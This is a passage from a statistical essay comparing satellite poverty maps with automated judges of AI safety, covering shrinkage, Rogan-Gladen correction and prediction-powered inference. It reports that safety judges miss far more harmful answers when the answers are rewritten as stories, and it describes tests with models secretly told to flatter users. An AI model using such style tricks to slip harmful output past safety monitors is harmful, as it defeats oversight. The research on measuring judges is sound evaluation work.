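In a second check, which did not rely on hand-made scores, Gupta and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to behave oddly in ten different ways, such as flattering the user or becoming more and more peppy as the conversation went on. For each oddity, Bloom ran 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with its unaltered counterpart, and repeated this three times. The judge had no access to the hidden instructions. In nine of the ten cases, the altered model scored clearly higher. The exception was self-promotion, and when the developers read those transcripts, they found that the unaltered model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

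This check has the advantage of a known answer, whereas hand-made scores may be wrong. It's also fairly easy, because a model told to flatter people will do it a lot. Developers usually want to compare ordinary models, which can differ much less. If one model fails 2% of the time and another 3%, 100 transcripts of each will contain about two and three failures, too few for even a perfect judge to tell reliably which model is worse.

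The comparison with altered models also tests the model that invents the situations and plays the user, which the 40 transcripts could not test. When GPT-5 replaced Opus 4.1 in that role, with Opus 4.1 still judging, the gap between the peppy model and its counterpart shrank from about six points to one. Even if the judge scores every transcript correctly, the evaluation can miss a behaviour that the conversations never bring out.

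### Agreement and bias

When verdicts are simply yes or no, people often report the agreement rate, the share of outputs on which judge and expert give the same verdict. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, worked out how far off the judge's reported failure rate can be at a given agreement rate. If the agreement rate is *r*, the judge and the expert disagree on a share 1 − *r* of the outputs. The reported failure rate is too high by 1 − *r* if every disagreement is a false alarm, too low by 1 − *r* if every disagreement is a missed failure, and correct if the two kinds balance. The same agreement rate is compatible with all three cases, except that a judge can't miss more failures than there are, which limits how far the reported rate can fall below the true one.

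In the running example, the judge agrees with the experts on 9,490 of the 10,000 outputs, or 94.9%. The other 510 are 490 false alarms and 20 misses, so despite the high agreement, the reported failure rate is too high by 4.7 percentage points, close to the maximum of 5.1 possible at this agreement rate. A judge that never flagged anything would agree with the experts even more often, 98% of the time, but would catch no failures.

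Bias doesn't change a ranking if it is the same for every model. But suppose a second model produces 500 unsafe outputs in 10,000, a true failure rate of 5%, in a style that is harder for the judge to read. The judge catches 300 of the 500 and wrongly flags 100 safe outputs, so it reports a failure rate of 4%. It reported 6.7% for the first model, whose true rate is 2%. The safer model now looks worse, even though the judge agrees with the experts on 97% of the second model's outputs, a higher share than for the first.

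Dorner and colleagues show that if we know only that agreement is *r* for both models, their ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − *r*), or 10.2 percentage points at 94.9% agreement. The best models often differ by only a few points on a benchmark, so guaranteeing their ranking from agreement alone would require more than 99% agreement for every model. This is the worst case, and a judge may well make similar mistakes on two versions of the same model, which would leave their order intact. The developer has to audit some outputs from both versions to find out.

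### Judging a better model

The bias can also depend on how good the model is. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then grades other models by whether they give the same answers. Model A gets those 80 right and five more, so its true score is 85. It disagrees with the judge only on those five, so the judge gives it 95. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95, but the judge gives it 85. Among models that are better than the judge in this way, each additional correct answer lowers the grade by one mark, so the judge ranks them in reverse order.

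Dorner and colleagues prove this for yes-or-no questions and for models that are right wherever the judge is right. Real models don't fit that description perfectly, although earlier research found that better classifiers mostly get right what weaker ones do. With more than two possible answers, the reversal is less complete because two models can be wrong in different ways, but it can still seriously distort a ranking. Llama-3 70B gets 79% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yet using its answers in place of the official ones badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models of mid-2024.

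This problem is often less serious in safety evaluation, where the judge may have the easier job, since recognising instructions for a weapon takes less skill than writing them. It is more serious when the judge has to redo the model's work to check it. For example, when the task is to review a program with a well-hidden security flaw, a judge that can't find the flaw will mark down a model that correctly reports it and approve one that overlooks it. The same paper also gives a limit on how much expert labelling a judge can save when the model it assesses is better than the judge.

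### What a validation report should state

For yes-or-no verdicts, the most useful addition to the agreement rate is the four counts behind it. In the running example, an audit of 500 random outputs would, on average, find nine unsafe outputs that the judge flagged, one that it missed, about 25 safe outputs that it flagged and 465 that it didn't. Readers can then see that the judge flagged about 34 outputs when only ten were unsafe. The observed sensitivity of 90%, based on only ten unsafe outputs, is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

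Developers should report the counts separately for each model under evaluation, because the bias may differ between models. They should also explain how they chose the cases and how the share that were unsafe compares with the share they expect in use. If the judge gives scores and a cut-off determines which ones count as failures, as in Bloom, readers need to know how often people's scores and the judge's fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. It also helps to know how often two experts agree.

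A report on a wealth map should give the map's typical error in the units of the index, alongside R². If a programme will use the map to select villages, the report should also state the errors at that programme's poverty line, or the share of the poorest villages that the programme would find with the money available. *Poverty Mapping*, a 2026 review of the field, also recommends uncertainty estimates for each place, particularly for regions with little data, people who leave few digital traces, and places close to the eligibility threshold. In Sri Lanka, Algama and colleagues found that errors were 10.8% larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours than in the third that differed least. The first group would include both poor villages surrounded by richer ones and rich villages surrounded by poorer ones, so a map's makers would have to report the two separately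 to show how many poor villages they miss.

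## Why proxies understate differences, and how the understatement is corrected

Wealth maps tend to overestimate the wealth of poor villages and underestimate that of rich ones. They therefore understate the gap between them, and a programme that makes villages richer appears to achieve less than it did. This happens even when the model that produces the map is trained as planned. An automated judge distorts the failure rates of AI models in much the same way.

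### Why the best guess is too cautious

Suppose 100 villages look identical in satellite images, so the model has to give them all the same prediction. In surveys, 90 of them score 20 on a wealth index from 0 to 100 and the other ten score 60. If the model predicts 20, it is right for 90 villages, but its squared errors for the other ten total 16,000. If it predicts the average, 24, the total across all 100 is 14,400, the lowest possible. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to predict 24, which is four points too high for the poorer villages and 36 points too low for the richer ones.

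Scarce data has a similar effect. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) gives the example of a village that looks as if its index should be 80. If the training data includes only one such village and thousands with an index around 70, the model will predict something closer to 70.

This tendency is called *shrinkage*. A common check, which groups villages by predicted wealth, doesn't reveal it, because the villages with a prediction of 24 have an average surveyed wealth of 24. Shrinkage appears only when someone sorts the villages by surveyed wealth instead. A ministry that wants the best single guess for one village has no reason to change the prediction.

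The fit of the map determines how much it shrinks. In an ideal model, the errors have no relation to the predictions, because the model could use any such relation to predict better. The covariance between the prediction *G* and the surveyed index *H* is then just the variance of *G*. If we draw the best straight line for *G* against *H*, its slope is

slope = covariance of *G* and *H* / variance of *H* = variance of *G* / variance of *H*

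For an ideal model, this ratio also equals R². A map with an R² of 0.75 therefore shows about three quarters of the real difference between rich and poor places.

### From shrunken predictions to shrunken effects

The simplest description of a shrunken map is a straight line:

*G* = *kT* + *m* + *e*

Here *T* is a village's true wealth, *k* is the slope, *m* is a constant, and *e* is noise that averages zero. Now suppose that a government picks villages at random for a programme and uses the map to measure its effect. The average prediction in the treated villages is *k* times their average wealth, plus *m*, plus their average noise. The same holds for the untreated villages. When we subtract one average from the other, *m* cancels. The noise cancels too, as long as it has the same average in both groups, which leaves

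measured effect = *k* × true effect

This understatement is called *attenuation*. With a slope of 0.79, a programme that raises wealth by five points appears to raise it by 3.95. Adding more villages narrows the confidence interval around 3.95 but doesn't bring the estimate closer to five.

The slope of 0.79 comes from Pettersson and colleagues, who trained models on satellite images of about 69,000 surveyed African neighbourhoods. The models' R² was between 0.74 and 0.76, so the slope was close to what the ideal-model rule predicts. They also simulated 51 programmes with known effects. The simulated predictions had an R² of about 0.5, and the uncorrected predictions recovered only 0.535 of each effect's true size.

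Attenuation also occurs without the straight line. *Program Evaluation with Remotely Sensed Outcomes* (Rambachan, Singh and Viviano, 2024) proves a similar result for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a farmer burned a field. If the treatment changes the images only by changing the outcome, and the images predict the outcome imperfectly, an effect calculated from the predictions is the true effect times a factor below one. About half of the papers with such outcomes in leading general economics journals from 2015 to 2024 calculated effects this way.

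The correction can be large in practice. In Punjab, India, researchers offered to pay farmers not to burn their crop residue. The usual method gave a reduction in burning of 7.5 percentage points, and the corrected method of Rambachan and colleagues gave about 14. But the standard errors were 3.8 and 7.8 points, so the data are compatible with a much smaller correction. The argument for the higher figure depends mostly on the proof and its assumptions.

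Attenuation can reverse the sign of an average effect if the map shrinks changes more in some places than in others. Suppose a programme raises wealth by four points in towns, where the map shows 30% of any change, and lowers it by two points in an equal number of villages, where the map shows 90%. The true average effect is a gain of one point. The map shows a gain of 1.2 points in the towns and a loss of 1.8 in the villages, which averages to a loss of 0.3.

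### Restoring the scale

The most direct remedy is *linear calibration*. The map's makers set aside some surveyed villages that they did not use for training, fit the straight line to them, and solve it for wealth:

corrected prediction = (*G* − *m*) / *k*

Any effect calculated from the corrected predictions is then *k* times the true effect divided by *k*, which is the true effect.

*Tweedie's correction* does not apply the same stretch everywhere. It uses the density *p*, which describes how common each predicted value is. Shrinkage has pulled the predictions toward the crowded values, so the correction pushes them back out, most strongly where the density changes fastest relative to its height:

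corrected prediction = *G* − σ² × (slope of log *p* at *G*)

Here σ² is the variance of the prediction errors. If the predictions follow a bell curve and R² is 0.75, a village predicted to be 1 standard deviation above average moves to 1.33, the same result as dividing by 0.75. The two methods differ when the distribution is lopsided. Pettersson and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign, which is correct for removing noise added to the true values. In their experiments, which leave out the division by *k*, a plus sign would pull predictions further toward the most common values. Their corrected predictions moved outward, so their calculations presumably used a minus sign.

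Ratledge and colleagues (2022) changed the training instead, for a study of electricity access in Uganda that first appeared as *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* (2021). Their method sorts the training villages into five groups by surveyed wealth and works out the average error in each group. The model then has to minimise

mean squared error + λ × (largest squared average error in any of the five groups)

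where the researchers choose the penalty's strength, λ. A model that predicts every poor village too rich now pays for it twice.

Pettersson and colleagues compared these methods in their simulation. A slope of 1 means that, on average, a method recovers effects at their full size.

| Method | What it requires | Slope | Average error in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | nothing | 0.535 | 0.48 |
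| Ratledge loss | retraining the model | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Linear calibration | surveyed villages kept out of training | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | an estimate of the error variance and the density | 0.995 | 0.04 |

The Ratledge loss did much better on the real survey data, where the researchers tried several penalty strengths and kept the one with the least shrinkage. The slope rose to 0.99, but R² fell from 0.74–0.76 to 0.67–0.70.

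Any correction that brings the slope to 1 has to lose roughly that much fit. Dividing an ideal map's predictions by 0.75 also magnifies their errors, so the error variance rises from 25% to 33% of the variance in wealth, and R² falls from 0.75 to 0.67. Linear calibration loses just as much fit for single villages, but it leaves the original map intact. A ministry can use the original predictions as its best guess for each village, and an evaluator can use the corrected ones to measure effects. Both rank the villages in the same order.

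The simulation leaves out some difficulties of real data, so Pettersson and colleagues also tested the correction on 29 groups of aid projects funded by China or the World Bank. They compared the wealth of surveyed neighbourhoods in districts that had a project to the wealth of neighbourhoods elsewhere, and calculated each difference once from the surveys and once from the map. Without correction, the map's differences had a slope of 0.958 against the surveyed ones, so they were only about 4% too small. Tweedie's correction raised the slope to 0.998 and reduced the average error from 0.69 to 0.57 points.

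So there was much less shrinkage to correct here than the slope of 0.79 suggests, and most of the error remained after the correction. For the World Bank's communications projects, the uncorrected map overstated the difference, the opposite of attenuation: it showed 1.6 points, while the surveyed difference was 0.5. Many of the other differences were between 10 and 25 points, probably because the projects were in places that were already richer. The test shows that the map reproduces large differences between places well, but it provides less evidence about whether the map can measure a project's effect of one or two points.

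Random errors in the survey can also make linear calibration overcorrect. The slope of 0.79 comes from regressing the map's estimates on surveyed wealth, and survey errors flatten that line. If the survey's reliability is 0.93, as in the earlier example with 26 households per village, the slope against true wealth is 0.79/0.93, or 0.85. A true effect of five points then appears on the map as 4.25, and dividing by 0.79 gives a corrected estimate of 5.4.

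### The same equation for a yes-or-no judge

A judge of AI outputs usually isn't trained to predict a failure rate, but its errors lead to the same straight line. Let θ be the true failure rate. The flagged outputs are the failures that the judge catches plus its false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

flagged share = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

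The slope *k* is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the constant *m* is the false-alarm rate. In the running example, *k* is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85 and *m* is 0.05, so a failure rate of 2% produces a flagged share of 0.85 × 2% + 5% = 6.7%.

This judge overstates every failure rate below one third and understates every rate above it, just as a poverty map makes poor villages look richer and rich villages look poorer than they are. It also understates improvements. If a developer halves the failure rate from 2% to 1%, the flagged share falls by only 13%, from 6.7% to 5.85%.

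Solving the equation for θ gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests for disease:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, that is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%, which is the true rate. But the correction needs accurate error rates. If the developer puts specificity at 94% instead of 95%, the corrected rate falls to 0.8%. At 96% it rises to 3.1%, and at 93% it is negative. Errors in sensitivity matter much less here, because there are few unsafe outputs for the judge to miss. With a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate is 2.3%.

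### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide a confidence interval that takes the uncertainty in the error rates into account. Before some adjustments for small samples, the variance of the corrected rate is the sum of three terms, divided by *k*²:

- flagged share × (1 − flagged share) / number of outputs the judge scored
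- (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of safe outputs audited
- θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of unsafe outputs audited

In the running example, an audit of 500 random outputs contains about 490 safe outputs and 10 unsafe ones. The specificity term makes up about 90% of the total variance, so having the judge score another million outputs would hardly reduce it. The 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to about 4.7%.

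The developer would do better to ignore the judge and use only the experts' labels. The experts found ten unsafe outputs in 500, which gives an interval of about 1.1% to 3.6% for the failure rate. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when half of the outputs are failures and, by the same formula, above about 98% when 2% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

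The correction removes the bias. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave biased win rates for all six models in the test, and the corrected win rates were close to the human ones. The 95% intervals contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The correction is more useful when the experts' labels come from an earlier audit. It assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the audited outputs as on the new ones, but the share of failures can differ. A developer could therefore calibrate the judge on a set in which half of the outputs are unsafe, then apply the correction to a model that rarely fails.

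Developers often need only some assurance that the failure rate is below a limit, not its exact value. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. The test starts by assuming that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and uses the straight line to calculate the flagged share to expect if the rate is exactly at the limit. It then lowers that figure to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge. The model passes only if its flagged share is below the lowered figure. The test is meant to pass a model at or above the limit no more than 5% of the time, but with few labels this holds only approximately.

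Suppose the limit in the running example is 3%. At that failure rate, the judge would flag 0.85 × 3% + 5% = 7.55% of outputs. The uncertainty from the 500 audited outputs lowers the cutoff to about 5.9%. The judge flags 6.7% of the model's outputs, so the model fails the test even though its true failure rate is 2%. If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the cutoff would be about 7.1% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the difference in performance between tests with estimated and known error rates the "oracle gap". In their experiments, tests based on prediction-powered inference (PPI), which uses expert labels to correct the judge's average directly, were usually more likely to pass a safe model, but they didn't close the gap either. Feng and colleagues also warn that their approximations may be less precise when failures are rare.

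### When the treatment changes the errors

The derivation of attenuation assumed that the noise had the same average in treated and untreated villages. All the corrections that use old labels depend on this. If the treatment itself shifts the predictions by an amount *d*, apart from any change in wealth, then

measured effect = *k* × true effect + *d*

and dividing by *k* gives the true effect plus *d*/*k*.

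*Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact* gives the example of a new road. Roads are more common in richer places, so a model may use them to predict wealth. Suppose a government builds a road and nobody becomes richer, but the map's prediction rises by three points. Linear calibration with a slope of 0.79 divides this false effect by 0.79, which increases it to 3.8 points.

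The simulation by Pettersson and colleagues couldn't detect such a problem because they generated the artificial image data from each village's wealth alone, so the treatment could change the data only by changing wealth. The near-perfect slopes show that the corrections work when the assumption holds. The researchers caution that the corrections don't remove every kind of bias.

The assumption is more plausible for some treatments than for others. In the crop-burning experiment, the classifier used infrared and other light from the soil, which a contract is unlikely to change unless the farmer stops burning. A safety intervention changes the text the judge reads. Training a model to refuse more politely or to explain its reasoning may change how often the judge is wrong as well as how often the model is unsafe.

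Judges react to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. People who labelled the new versions almost always agreed with the original labels. Of the four open-source safety judges tested, one missed 12% of the harmful answers in the original style and 36% when they were written as stories. For two others, the share missed rose from 50% to 70% and from 2% to 12%. The fourth missed slightly fewer, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points made little difference. With only 50 harmful answers, the smaller changes may be chance, but the rise from 12% to 36% means 12 more missed answers.

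The problem isn't limited to these judges, which are small and date from 2024. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) also found that the language and style of an answer can affect how consistent a judge's verdicts are. Models also differ in style without any intervention. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that judges react to apologies and that some models apologise more than others, which can make models appear to differ in safety when they don't.

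The table below shows how such changes would affect the running example. In each row, the developer corrects the new flagged share using the old sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%.

| After the intervention | True failure rate | Flagged share | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 2% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Sensitivity falls to 66% | 2% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Specificity rises to 97% | 2% | 4.7% | below 0 |
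| Failures halve, specificity falls to 94% | 1% | 6.8% | 2.2% |

A fall of 24 points in sensitivity, as large as the worst case in the style experiment, makes a useless intervention look moderately successful. A rise of two points in specificity makes the intervention appear to have eliminated failures. In the last row the intervention works, but the developer would conclude that it had made the model slightly worse. When failures are rare, a small change in the false alarm rate can therefore distort the result more than a large change in the miss rate.

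Small changes in a judge's accuracy matter for common outcomes as well. In an example from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026), a new version of a system passes 65% of its tests, two points more than the old one. If the judge is three points less likely to recognize the new version's successes, the measured pass rate falls by 0.25 points. Epidemiologists call this kind of difference in error rates between groups *differential misclassification*. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies the idea to AI judges and concludes that researchers should validate a judge for each comparison.

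### Whether old labels are enough

Pettersson and colleagues say their corrections have the advantage of needing no new labels. One team could make a map, measure its shrinkage once, and let other researchers use it to evaluate any number of programmes. They call this "one map, many trials". Their argument is largely about the cost of new surveys.

The predictions give only one number, the measured effect, which depends on two unknowns, the true effect and *d*. Old labels can determine *k*, but if they all come from untreated villages or from the model before the intervention, they contain no information about *d*. Re-checking the judge on old outputs doesn't help either. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests whether an update has changed a judge by having it repeatedly score a fixed set of human-labeled outputs. This method detected a switch to a different version of the judge model in 60 out of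 60 runs. But because the outputs never change, it can't detect when the same judge makes different errors on a new style of answer.

Some checks need no new labels. Rambachan and colleagues note that if the assumptions hold, different ways of summarising the same images should give the same effect. A clear disagreement would be a warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because both summaries may contain the same false signal, and the check can easily miss a problem in a noisy study. In the crop-burning experiment, two summaries gave effects of 14 and 19 percentage points, and the test did not detect a difference between them. Researchers can also report how large *d* would have to be to overturn their conclusion, although they still wouldn't know its actual size.

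Checking the assumption directly requires labels from treated cases. Rambachan and colleagues had them for an Indian programme that paid benefits through biometric smartcards, because administrative data recorded poverty in both treated and untreated villages. They compared images of treated and untreated villages with the same poverty status. They found no clear difference for two income-based measures of poverty, but for the consumption-based measure the test narrowly rejected the assumption. Those labels already existed, but nobody has yet labelled outputs from a new safety intervention, so in practice the check requires new labels there.

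Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their correction can fail if length or style affects the judge. They suggest estimating separate error rates for, say, short and long answers, and correcting each group separately. That works if the earlier audit included enough answers of each kind, but not if the intervention produces a style the experts have never labelled.

The argument about cost is also weaker for AI. Auditing 500 outputs from the new model at 15 minutes each takes 125 hours and costs far less than a national survey. An audit of that size would reveal only a large change in the judge's errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in specificity from 95% to 97%, the experts would have to label about 1,500 safe outputs from before the intervention and 1,500 from after it. With that many labels from both versions, the developer could compare failure rates directly, without assuming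 anything about the judge.

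## Combining many cheap scores with a few expert labels

Even when experts have to label new outputs, the judge's scores are still useful, because they cover thousands of outputs that no expert will read and contain some information about the failure rate. Similarly, a wealth map is still useful to a ministry that pays for a new survey. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines the expert labels or survey data with the judge's scores or map estimates to estimate an average, such as a model's failure rate or a region's mean wealth. It doesn't improve the score of any single output or village.

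### Averaging the proxy and subtracting its error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the proxy's average over a large number *N* of unlabelled cases. They then subtract its average error on a random sample of *n* labelled cases:

estimate = average of *G* over the *N* unlabelled cases − average of (*G* − *H*) over the *n* labelled cases

In the running example, the judge flags 6.7% of outputs. In an average audit of 500, it flags about 34 outputs and the experts find ten unsafe ones, so the judge overstates the failure rate by 4.7 percentage points. Subtracting that from 6.7% gives the true rate of 2%. The developer doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and the same formula works for a wealth index. Over many repetitions, the proxy's two averages cancel out and leave the average of *H*, however bad the proxy is.

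This works only if the labelled cases are a random draw from the same population as the rest, and if nobody has fitted the proxy to those labels. A developer who rewrites the judge's instructions after reading the audited outputs breaks the second condition, because the judge will then make fewer mistakes on those outputs than on others. The second condition is hard to meet for wealth maps, since the surveys are also the training data. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) address this by training several models, each on all but one part of the labelled data, and measuring each model's errors on the part it hasn't seen. This gave more precise estimates than setting aside a fixed share of the labels for training.

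Survey statisticians have long used the basic formula, which they call the "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues included remote sensing among their first demonstrations of PPI, and *AutoEval Done Right* uses PPI to evaluate AI models, for example with people's votes from Chatbot Arena. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps*, extended its use with maps to estimating relationships between variables, such as the effect of conservation zones on deforestation. Their estimates were more reliable than estimates that treated the map as exact, and more precise than estimates from ground data alone.

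PPI can also correct for the new road that makes villages look richer than they are. If surveyors visit a random sample of villages with the road and another of villages without it, PPI removes the false gain by subtracting each group's average error.

### When the correction adds noise

The two averages come from different cases, so their variances add up:

variance of the estimate = variance of *G* / *N* + variance of (*G* − *H*) / *n*

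An estimate from the expert labels alone would have variance Var(*H*)/*n*. When *N* is very large, PPI is therefore more precise only if the proxy's errors vary less than the labels do. In the running example, the errors have a variance of 0.049 and the labels have a variance of 0.020. An audit of 500 therefore gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 percentage points with PPI and 1.2 points with the labels alone.

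The judge's false alarms add noise to the PPI estimate. Suppose the audit contains exactly ten unsafe outputs and the judge flags nine of them. The labels alone give the correct failure rate, 2%. The audit contains 24.5 false alarms on average, but it could easily contain 20 or 29. With 20, PPI estimates a failure rate of 2.9%, and with 29 it estimates 1.1%.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

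estimate = average of *H* in the audit + λ × (average of *G* elsewhere − average of *G* in the audit)

A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's scores, and a weight of 1 gives the original PPI. When *N* is very large, the best weight is the covariance of *G* and *H* divided by the variance of *G*. For a yes-or-no judge, this equals the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe minus the share of unflagged outputs that are unsafe. In the running example, it is 180/670 − 20/9,330, or 0.27, so a flag counts as about a quarter of a failure. With only 9,500 unlabelled outputs, the best weight is slightly lower, at 0.25. With that weight, the audits with 20 and 29 false alarms give estimates of 2.2% and 1.8%.

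If the audit happens to draw too many unsafe outputs, it will usually also contain too many outputs that the judge flagged, and the formula then lowers the estimate. The margin of error falls to 1.1 points, slightly smaller than with the labels alone. In large samples, the weighted version is never worse than the labels alone, because the weight of a useless judge goes to zero.

The original PPI gives a more precise estimate than the labels alone only if the best weight is above one half. For a yes-or-no judge, this requires more than half of its flags to be correct. A wealth map trained to minimise squared error usually meets the condition easily, because villages it places at 24 points, for example, have an actual average of about 24, so its best weight is close to 1.

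### How many labels a proxy saves

If *N* is very large, the variance that remains for each label is

variance of *H* − 2λ × covariance of *G* and *H* + λ² × variance of *G*

At the best weight, this comes to the variance of *H* times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between *G* and *H*. The *label-saving factor* is how many times more labels would be needed for the same precision without the proxy:

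label-saving factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

The factor is smaller when the number of proxy scores is limited, because ρ² is multiplied by *N*/(*N* + *n*). Dorner and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no scores, no unbiased estimate from the same labels and scores can do better unless it also uses information about the outputs.

A wealth map with a squared correlation of 0.75 gives a factor of up to four, so 100 surveyed villages can produce as precise an average as 400 would without the map. But the correlation has to hold within the region whose average the ministry wants. In the 59-country comparison mentioned earlier, the squared correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.85, giving factors of about 1.2 to 6.7. For changes in village wealth over time, Yeh and colleagues explained at most 17% of the variation, so the factor is only about 1.2.

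The judge in the running example has a squared correlation of 0.23 and a factor of 1.3. This isn't because it is careless. The same judge would be nearly as useful as the map if failures were common:

| True failure rate | Flags that are correct | Squared correlation | Label-saving factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 27% | 0.23 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.01 | 1.01 |

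Wealth varies from village to village, so the ministry learns something from nearly every prediction. Unsafe outputs are rare, however, and the judge can mistakenly flag any of thousands of safe ones. To make the judge more useful, a developer should therefore reduce its false alarms first. At a failure rate of 2%, raising the sensitivity from 90% to 100% increases the factor from 1.3 to 1.4, while raising the specificity from 95% to 99.5% increases it from 1.3 to 3.4.

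### The factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues also prove that the factor can't exceed two if the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the model's score. For safety, the score is the share of outputs that are safe. In the running example, 98% of the model's outputs are safe and the judge agrees with the experts 94.9% of the time, so the limit applies.

The proof is short for a judge that does better than chance. The condition means that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model has failures. The mistakes are misses plus false alarms, and the failures are misses plus correct flags, so there must be at least as many false alarms as correct flags. At most half of the flags are then correct, so the best weight is at most one half. The squared correlation is the best weight times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The factor in parentheses can't be more than 1,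 so the squared correlation is also at most one half. In the running example, there are 490 false alarms and 180 correct flags, and the squared correlation is 0.27 × 0.85 = 0.23.

Dorner and colleagues are mainly concerned with new models that are more capable than their judges. In safety evaluation, even a good judge can make more mistakes than the model has failures, because the model may rarely fail. They also show more generally that if the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model has failures, with ε no greater than 1, it can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. To save more than nine tenths of the labels in the running example, the judge would have to make fewer than 40 mistakes in 10,000 outputs.

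A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any expert labels. A judge that flags 2% of outputs at random has a label-saving factor of 1, even though it gives the right failure rate on average and agrees with the experts 96% of the time, more often than the judge in the running example.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the correlations for real models to see what factors are possible in practice. On MMLU, they used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges and compared their verdicts with the official answers. The factor stayed below two, often well below, for every model they evaluated except Llama 2 7B, which was much weaker than the best judges. On MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two answers, with GPT-4 as the judge, the factor came close to two for some models but didn't reach it.

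They then had a judge, Llama 3.1 405B, give the probability it assigned to each model's answer instead of a yes or no. This raised the factor for every model. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is only slightly less accurate than the judge, but remained below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are old now, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are involved. A judge can still save much more when checking is far easier than doing the task, or when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator.

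### PPI and the Rogan-Gladen correction

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the same audit differently, by estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity and solving for the failure rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the two approaches when the audited outputs are a random sample of all outputs. They prove that in large samples Rogan-Gladen is always less precise than even the original PPI, unless the judge is perfect. Weighted PPI is at least as precise as either, and for yes-or-no verdicts no other method of this general kind can beat it. Their formulas give these results for the running example:

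| Method, with 500 audited outputs | 95% margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 1.2 |
| Original PPI | 2.0 |
| Weighted PPI | 1.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 2.3 |

Rogan-Gladen does worst partly because it divides by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which magnifies every error, especially when the judge is inaccurate. In Chen and colleagues' simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from weighted PPI.

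They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair. They used a random 10% of the votes as labels, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Some of the intervals calculated from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in 1,000 repetitions. The 90% intervals from weighted PPI were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average, compared with 35 to 44 for the original PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen.

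The comparison doesn't include an estimate from the human votes alone. The textbook formula gives an interval about 25 points wide for 41 to 49 votes, so adding the judges brought no visible benefit here. Both judges were weak, with sensitivity and specificity that added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where guessing would give 1.

Rogan-Gladen is still better than PPI when the labels come from an earlier audit with a different share of unsafe outputs. PPI would subtract the wrong average error, because the judge's average error depends on that share.

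If the judge gives scores from 1 to 10, a single weight may not be the best way to use them, because the risk might be almost the same from 1 to 7 and then rise steeply. Chen and colleagues replace each score with an estimate of the average label at that score before applying the correction. In simulations where the relationship between scores and labels was curved, this gave narrower intervals than weighted PPI. But estimating those averages requires expert labels, and an audit with ten unsafe outputs provides little information about the risk at each of ten scores.

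### Restricting the judge's error rates

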